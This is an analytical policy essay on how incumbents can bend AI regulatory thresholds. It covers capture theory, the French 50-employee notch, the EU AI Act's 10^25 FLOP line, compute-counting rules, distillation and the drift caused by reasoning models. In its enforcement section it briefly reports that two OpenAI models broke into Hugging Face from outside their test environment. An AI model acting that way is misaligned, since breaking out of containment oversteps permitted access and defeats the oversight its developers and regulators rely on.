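# Compute and Capability Thresholds for Frontier AI: How Incumbents Bend Them and Which Designs Resist

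## What a regulatory threshold does and how an established firm can bend it

A regulatory threshold is a legal line between the firms or products that carry a duty and those that do not. Such lines are common in labour, tax and banking law, since most duties cost money and few legislators want to put the same paperwork on a bakery and an oil company. Since 2023, governments have begun to draw them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Legislators are worried about large harms, such as a model giving real help with a biological weapon. Only a few models could plausibly do such things, and the law needs a way to identify them.

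A compute threshold determines whether a rule applies by the amount of calculation used to train the model. A capability threshold uses what the model can do, and an entity threshold uses some feature of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. Established firms (incumbents) and the new or smaller firms that try to compete with them (entrants) both have a stake in which type a legislature chooses and where it sets the line, though entrants usually have fewer lobbyists.

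### Compute, capability and company size

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform while training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip. At 312 trillion operations a second, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

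A developer can estimate total training compute before training begins from the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text).

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is an approximation. For each token the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. So a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes

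6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is what roughly 48,000 A100 chips would produce in a week at full speed. It is just under the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and far below the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Training the model on two trillion more tokens would put it over the EU threshold.

Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter because it correlates with capability, costs little to calculate, and can be estimated before there is a model to test. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also check it. Because compute rises with spending, a high threshold exempts developers with less money. But they call compute a crude proxy for risk, and they would use capability tests, rather than compute, to decide which safety measures a developer must take. There is also no standard way to count compute. They would count only the main training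 run and leave out later fine-tuning, although they cite estimates that such later work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

A capability threshold measures what legislators fear more directly, but a developer has to build the model before anyone can test it, and people then have to agree on what the test shows. Entity thresholds avoid both problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. A regulator can check a company's revenue in its audited accounts, however the company trained its latest model. But this approach leaves out small companies with dangerous models.

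### Notches and bunching: the French 50-employee line

A regulatory threshold, whatever it measures, usually creates what economists call a notch, where a firm just above the threshold faces much heavier obligations than a firm just below it. Researchers then look for bunching, an unusually large number of firms or products just below the threshold.

The best-known example comes from French labour law. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, introduce a profit-sharing plan and take on several other duties. The economist Casey Mulligan (2013) pointed out that, as a result, more than twice as many firms report 49 employees as report 50, and more report 49 than 45, though the number of firms normally falls as size increases.

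Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this chart to estimate the cost of the duties. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, so the number of firms falls along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In France the line breaks at 50 employees. There are more firms than expected just below that size and fewer just above it, and then the line resumes at a lower level. They inferred from this downward shift, in their revised estimates of 2016, that the duties cost a firm about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, a firm that decides to cross the threshold goes straight to about 59 employees, because a smaller expansion would not repay the extra cost. They estimated the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, large firms lost somewhat, and small firms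 gained because they hired at lower wages and escaped the duties.

These figures rest on headcounts that employers declare on their tax returns. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the same headcount from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The paper then compared the two numbers firm by firm. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% around the threshold. Firms with 50 real employees tended to leave out one, firms with 51 tended to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

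The misreporting also seems to have helped firms avoid the duty to have a works council. The share of firms with one jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passes 49. Garicano and colleagues considered cheating but doubted that it mattered much, given the penalties for lying to the authorities. They also obtained similar cost estimates from payroll data, because their method relies mainly on the downward shift and less on the spike. That defence has some force, but their estimate assumes that firms above the threshold actually carry the duties, and Askenazy and colleagues give good reason to think many did not. The 3.4% estimate should therefore be lowered, though nobody knows by how much. The bunching itself seems to come mostly from how firms reported their headcount.

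### Who gains from a line

Small firms gained in the French estimates, but that result depends on where the threshold was set. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI safety law costs every firm in scope $5 million a year for auditors, lawyers and testing staff. That is 0.1% of revenue for an incumbent with $5 billion in revenue, but 10% for an entrant with $50 million, which may be more than the entrant's whole profit.

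If the threshold is low enough to cover both firms, the incumbent can still gain more than it pays to comply. Suppose the entrant gives up and the incumbent picks up half of the entrant's sales, worth $25 million. At a 20% profit margin, those sales earn $5 million, which covers the incumbent's entire compliance bill. The incumbent profits more if it can also raise prices or if other entrants never start. A lasting advantage of this kind is called entrenchment.

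If the threshold is instead $500 million in revenue, between the two firms, the advantage shifts to the entrant because only the incumbent pays. If the entrant later grows to that size, it will pay too, but the $5 million will then be 1% of its revenue.

Third, the threshold could sit just above the incumbent's current models. No developer would then have to pay for compliance today, and the incumbent could tell the public that a law is in place. If the threshold is set in training compute, an entrant that tries to get ahead by training a model larger than the incumbent's best takes on the full cost of compliance just as it becomes a serious rival. The incumbent's next model would also cross the threshold, so this advantage is short-lived unless the threshold is raised before then.

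All of this can happen under a good law. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the views of the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts that rules can do good on balance and still hold back competitors. His example is the requirement that drug makers prove a new drug safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators.

### Five routes of manipulation

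A firm that wants to bend a threshold can go about it in five ways.

- **Placing the line:** the firm gets legislators to set the number where it spares the firm or burdens its rivals.
- **Choosing the measure:** the firm gets legislators to count something on which it scores low or its rivals score high.
- **Measuring oneself:** the firm supplies the figure or runs the test that decides whether it is in scope, and shades the result.
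- **Redesigning to fall below the line:** the firm alters its product or structure just enough to escape the rule, while keeping most of what the rule was meant to control.
- **Controlling later changes:** the firm influences whether, when and in which direction the line moves after the law has passed.

The French employers who left out one or two workers could do so because they measured their own size. If they had really stopped hiring at 49, they would have been redesigning their firms to stay under the threshold. Better data would stop the false declarations but would not change a real decision to stay small.

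### Theories of capture

Economists have studied this kind of influence for decades as regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In 1971, George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and benefit from it, and that any industry with enough political power will use the state to keep out new rivals. One of his examples is a threshold, the weight limit that every US state placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Across the 48 states, Stigler found lower limits where railroad hauls were short and trucks therefore competed most directly with trains, and higher limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good.

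Stigler thought small firms sometimes do better than the biggest ones under regulation. They have votes and sympathetic legislators, so they have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a dominant firm can push up its competitors' costs instead of selling at a loss to drive them out. It can do this through a regulation that it can satisfy cheaply, for instance, and it profits as long as the market price rises by more than its own average cost, even if the competitors stay in business. *Raising rivals fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) observes that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. Much of the cost of an AI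 safety law would be fixed. A fixed cost does not change what it costs a rival to serve one more customer, so a rival that stays in the market has no new reason to raise its price. The incumbent gains mainly if the rival leaves or never enters, which is why the 10% in the example above matters more than the $5 million.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described how a moral campaign for regulation can also serve commercial interests. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The coalition was effective because the Baptists were sincere.

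In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf thinks AI has enormous potential for regulatory capture, describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably bring, and criticizes several proposed remedies. These are reasons for caution, but concluding that a particular AI law has been bent requires evidence about that law.

### Telling manipulation from advocacy

That evidence is hard to get. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a standard book on the subject, count something as capture only if industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, so a rule that firms happen to like does not qualify. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) argue that much of the literature shows only that decisions correlate with what industry wanted, which would also happen if industry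 had the better argument or if its interest and the public's coincided. Scholars long held, for example, that broadcasters captured the Federal Radio Commission in 1927 and blocked new channels. According to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the Carpenter and Moss book, later archival research found that engineers, radio manufacturers and amateurs had opposed the expansion too, and that some of its strongest supporters were broadcasters.

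Stigler's correlations on truck weight limits leave room for doubt, since a state with poor roads has a legitimate reason to keep heavy trucks off them. The limits in Texas and Louisiana are better evidence. Both states allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served one railroad station but only 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so the distinction makes sense only as protection for railroads.

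The same test works for AI thresholds, which is whether the rule has a feature that the firm's commercial position can explain and the stated danger cannot. One example would be a proposed threshold that rises each time the firm's own models get larger, with no new finding about risk. Stronger evidence would be private drafts or messages that contradict the firm's public reasons, or behaviour that changes exactly at the threshold, as the French declarations did. A firm is probably sincere if it argues in public for a rule that costs it more than its rivals, and keeps doing so when its market position changes. Many cases will be mixed, because a firm can believe in a rule and profit from it. Some thresholds also go wrong without any firm influencing them. Heim and Koessler note that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will cover more and more developers with modest resources,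 which could turn a rule meant for the largest firms into a burden on entrants.

An article in ProMarket suggests departure from the legislature's intent as one possible benchmark for regulatory capture. This benchmark can help when an agency later interprets or updates a threshold. It is less useful when firms helped write the threshold into the statute, because the legislature's intent is then partly the firms' own.

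Critics can also misuse the accusation of capture. Wallach observes that once they call an agency captured, they no longer have to show why its policy is bad, because anyone who defends the policy looks like a tool of special interests. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the capture argument to AI. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, and concludes that private governance, through voluntary standards bodies and insurers, may be preferable to public rules. Its reasoning about incentives is sound, but it identifies no AI rule that has actually driven out an entrant, and voluntary standards would leave incumbents at least as much room to measure themselves. Still, Wallach credits fear of capture with helping to end US rules that had kept competition out of air travel and trucking.

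Capture can also produce weak rules. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for industry pressure that leaves the public with less protection than it would otherwise have. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study, and the experts' main worry was that industry influence would leave AI with weak regulation or none at all.

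## The European Union's 10^25 line

The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who offers AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Every developer, or "provider", of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider whose model has "systemic risk" must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

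The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale danger, for instance to public health or security, that arises from a model's "high-impact capabilities". These match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

### The 2023 negotiations

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 dealt with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no duties for general-purpose models. In June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted for duties on all such models, with no compute threshold. Spain, which chaired the talks among member states that autumn, worked on a compromise that put heavier duties on only the most capable models.

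France, Germany and Italy objected, and in a joint paper of November 2023 they asked for binding rules on applications but only codes of conduct, at first without penalties, for the models themselves. France had a promising developer in Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and owned shares in it. American firms lobbied as well. OpenAI argued in a 2022 paper to EU officials, which TIME later obtained, that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

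The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. General-purpose models stayed in the Act, and the heavier duties applied above 10^25 FLOP.

This is good evidence of lobbying over whether the Act should cover models at all, but it doesn't show that any company picked the number, which has an innocent explanation. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) think that negotiators probably chose 10^25 to catch the most advanced models of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

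The number also suited Mistral. Its main public model that autumn had about 7 billion parameters, and by the 6 × N × D formula it would have needed some 240 trillion training tokens to reach the line. A threshold just below GPT-4 therefore fits both the stated danger and Mistral's commercial interest, so the test of looking for a feature that only the commercial interest explains is inconclusive here. But Mistral had argued for no binding line on models at all, and it lost. Some members of Parliament became more suspicious in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft after presenting itself as Europe's answer to the American companies. The partnership is a fair reason to doubt the argument about European independence, but it has little bearing on the choice of number.

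### From presumption to designation

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate a model's total compute before the main training run, since it has to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate and explaining how it calculated the figure. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total, because later training also counts.

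In the same notification, the provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it bears the burden of proving that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. It would usually do this by using actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size and training data. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because putting safeguards in place is one of the duties.

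Those duties continue while the Commission considers the rebuttal. They end if the Commission accepts it, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Rebuttal should get easier as the field advances, because the 10^25 figure is fixed while "high-impact capabilities" are defined by comparison with the best current models. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A developer with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have had a poor case in 2023, but has a much better one once the leading developers train with many times that amount. The Commission can therefore raise the effective threshold one model at a time by accepting rebuttals, without changing the 10^25 figure.

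Conversely, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25, bringing it into scope, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives examples: the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy, and the tools it can use. The provider can ask for reassessment six months after designation, but only with new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model as required, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider.

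Finally, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. Under the Act, it should do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware improve. It can also add benchmarks alongside the threshold.

### Counting the operations

A threshold in FLOP also needs rules for counting them. Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and it covers two methods. The parameter-based method uses the 6 × N × D formula. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

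C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the training run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak that the chips really achieve, usually between 20% and 60%. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. If the run lasted 90 days at 35% of peak speed, which are assumptions within the normal range, the total is

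25,000 × (7.8 × 10^6) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.35 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware method captures all the computation the chips did, including unusual training procedures that the simple formula misses. But developers cannot apply it to work done on computers they can't access. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the parameter method must count only the active ones. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both figures, because a large gap between them would be a reason to investigate.

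The Commission did not adopt that advice. Its guidelines let providers use any method, as long as the result is accurate to within 30% in their best judgement. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the line. Some tolerance is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it matters most to a developer aiming just below the threshold.

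The Act counts cumulative compute, which covers every activity meant to improve the model before release. If a developer has another model write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues noted that the Act's recital mentions synthetic data, but they would have left the compute for such data out of the count because developers can reuse the data like human writing.

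The Commission was also stricter about models built from other models. Suppose a developer uses ten models, each trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, as the starting point for one larger model. Erben and colleagues suggested counting only the largest of the ten, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, though they admitted that a developer could hide compute this way. Under the guidelines, the compute of all ten counts, for a total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the line.

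The count excludes compute used for safety tests and failed experiments. If a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, by training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs, the count also excludes the compute used to train the large model. This last exclusion could let a capable model stay below 10^25.

Industry had some influence on the technical advice. Erben and colleagues say that companies disclose little about their methods, and that much of their own guidance draws on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. Their approach also agrees in many respects with that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Regulators can hardly avoid such influence when the regulated firms hold most of the knowledge. The Commission chose a broader count than the experts did on both synthetic data and combined models, so there is little sign here that companies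 narrowed the measure.

The experts also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 caught too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year or setting it relative to the largest known training run, for example at one-tenth of that run's compute. They acknowledged an argument for lowering the threshold instead, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

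### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies train someone else's large model further instead of training one from scratch, and the Act does not specify when this makes them providers. Under the guidelines' indicative threshold, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

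An original model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula. A third of that is 10^25 FLOP.

| Further training by the modifier | Compute used | Result under the one-third rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 trillion tokens | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Not a provider |
| 3.4 trillion tokens | 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP | Provider of a model with systemic risk |

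The second company spends about 3% more on compute than the first but takes on all the duties, so the threshold is a notch, like the French one at 50 employees.

If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the 10^25 threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company in the example would reach that limit after only 1.1 trillion tokens. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can thus lower the limit for companies that build on its model. Developers have many other reasons for secrecy, so this is better described as a flaw in the rule than as manipulation.

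Few developers who modify a model will come near either figure. A single Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission says few modifications currently meet the test.

The more serious problem is that a small modification can matter. Erben and colleagues examined Tülu 405B, a modified version of a large open model that had taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. One stage of the modification, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, took only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 80,000. The average benchmark score rose modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can greatly improve particular capabilities that bear on systemic risk. The Commission could still treat a modifier far below one-third as a provider, because that figure is only indicative and the underlying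 test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

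The threshold was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes that year's amendments to the Act.

It is harder to say exactly who is in scope. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the law requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but no such list appears to be public. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) reports that the Commission does publish the names of companies that have signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. That list is a poor guide to who is in scope, because companies without a systemic-risk model may sign the code, and Meta, one of the largest developers, declined to sign, according to PPC Land.

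The Commission clearly has its own working list. On 24 August 2026 its AI Office, which applies these rules, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. But without a public list, outsiders cannot readily tell whether a provider has won a rebuttal or whether the Commission has designated a model below the line.

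Incidents at companies far above the threshold put the first real pressure on the system. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In September a Commission spokesman told providers to get their models under control and mentioned recall as a last resort, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that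 month.

The Commission has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

### Which routes the design closes

The Act deals best with redesign. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or distils a strong model into a smaller one, avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still designate its model. Keeping a model in-house does not reliably help either. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a European Commission Q&A, says the exemption for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that unreleased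 models are out of scope. The status of models in testing is still open to dispute, because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The threat of designation also depends on how much the Commission knows about models below the line.

The widest gap is that providers estimate their own compute, using a method they choose and with a 30% tolerance. The Commission can now ask for records and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, but Erben and colleagues doubt that thorough verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements. For example, cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer used, but it is unclear whether the Act entitles the Commission to that information. They suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This would catch a large understatement more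 easily than one of 10% or 20%, which would be enough to keep a developer near the line below it.

The Commission can look beyond compute when it designates a model, which partly protects the choice of measure. But every rule about what counts gives developers a reason to shift toward the kinds of work it excludes, and Erben and colleagues expect the definition to need frequent reassessment.

The Commission can amend the number, which lets it correct an outdated line but also gives companies an obvious place to direct their lobbying. The requirement to reflect the state of the art only loosely restrains the Commission when there are good arguments for moving the line either way. The guidelines include a small example of a change made openly. After a public consultation, the Commission raised the lower line, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose at all, to 10^23 FLOP. It explained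 that the smaller models in its draft were non-commercial research projects, which it did not think representative of what the Act should cover. Publishing such a reason lets outsiders check whether the change follows from the purpose of the rule.

### The objections of smaller European developers

European developers have objected mostly to the Act's burden and timing, and less to the 10^25 threshold. In July 2025 Mistral joined Airbus, ASML and other European companies in asking for a two-year pause that would have covered the rules for general-purpose models. Mistral also signed the Code of Practice that month, so it was not refusing to comply. The EU later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but kept the general-purpose rules on schedule.

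Critics object that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies, and the usual reply is that a small company is unlikely to cross the line. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article first published in a George Washington University law journal, makes the same argument about universities and individual researchers as well. The reply was convincing in 2023, when Mistral was far below 10^25, but it becomes less so once an ambitious entrant can cross the line while still well behind the leaders.

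The Act excuses developers from some documentation duties if they release a model freely, but the exemption ends once the model has systemic risk. Open-source developers object that a developer whose main commercial advantage is openness loses the exemption just as it becomes competitive. The argument for ending the exemption is that anyone can download and alter an open model, and the developer cannot withdraw it, so free access is no reason to relax the rules for a dangerous one. This seems right for a model that is among the most capable, but it is much weaker for one that crosses the 10^25 line years after the leaders did.

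In its guidelines, the Commission promises particular consideration to providers that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, so that they can still release their first one on time. A late entrant can also use the rebuttal, which is probably the best answer to its complaint. But it must assemble benchmark evidence to persuade the Commission and meet the full duties until the Commission decides, a delay that a large company can absorb far more easily.

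## How a fixed compute number drifts: reasoning models, distillation and cheaper training

The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. Developers have since learned to get much more capability from the same compute, and the largest developers have also used far more compute. As a result, some very capable models fall below the threshold, and many models above it are well behind the leading models.

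### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Until 2024, developers spent nearly all their training compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then mostly taught the model to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI gave post-training a bigger role with o1, released in September 2024. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers, to train o1 to reason at length before answering.

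In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, compared o1 with GPT-4o, the older model that OpenAI probably built it on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. But o1 also uses more compute when it answers, so the training does not explain the whole gain.

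Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put o1 at no more than about 4.2 × 10^25. Both models were above the EU threshold and below the 10^26 threshold in the US executive order, so the jump in capability from GPT-4o to o1 did not change their legal position.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a harder case for the threshold. It seemed to catch up with o1 within months. R1 has 37 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token), and DeepSeek pre-trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a later version of R1.

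DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that those steps used a fifth as much compute as pre-training, which brings the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the EU threshold. Even if a regulator had counted all of this compute, it could have brought the model into scope only by designation.

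Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was about 14%, which R1-Zero already exceeded.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its example, a developer that once had to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. If GPT-5 had followed the earlier trend, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

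This saving was partly temporary. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. If it starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it catches up after two tenfold increases, and further growth then noticeably raises the total. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

### What a training total leaves out

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the total. Some other uses do not, and the EU and the 2023 US order differ on which ones.

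| Use of compute | EU AI Act | 2023 US order |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counted, unless the data are public | Not counted |
| Training the large model that a smaller one learns from | Not counted | Not counted |
| Answering users after release | Not counted | Not counted |

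Epoch AI thinks a plain sum of training operations is flawed because it weights them all equally and misses important work outside the main training run. An operation in reasoning training can add far more capability than one in pre-training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3% of that model's training compute. Meta used distillation for its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models, and the practice is now common among leading developers. New York's original bill tried to close this gap for distilled models.

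Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% of the pre-training budget, although Epoch AI calls that an extreme case. Developers also train separate reward models to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says current rules ignore this compute, but that may not be true of the EU's definition, which covers any activity meant to improve a model before release.

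The third problem is that a model can become more capable after training if it has longer to reason, or if it can run code and search the web. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives the Claude model outside tools, which make it a much better programmer without any more training. A regulator who counted every training operation would still miss these gains.

Epoch AI wrote the critique with Google DeepMind staff, whose company's models the EU rules cover, so it comes partly from an interested party. But its main examples concern other companies' models, and it doesn't call for scrapping compute thresholds. It suggests better metrics, more testing of models, and rules for particular applications or whole organisations.

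### How fast capability gets cheaper

The effect of better methods on a threshold depends on how quickly they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that amount falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer needs

C(t) = C(0) / r^t.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r = 3 each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. A model matching one trained at the US threshold of 10^26 would then be just above the EU threshold of 10^25.

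The traditional estimate of algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year, from a 2024 study of pre-training by Ho and colleagues that used data from 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached the same figure from the prices developers charge. It found that the price of a given benchmark score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year, with about 3-fold left after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had guessed about 4-fold.

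More recent estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and found progress of 16- to 60-fold a year. It measured how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is what matters for a threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

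| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The range is wide because developers rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy too quickly to show long trends. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Some of the measured savings may be available only to large developers. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern model design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds for much larger models, a small developer gets a smaller efficiency gain from the same discovery.

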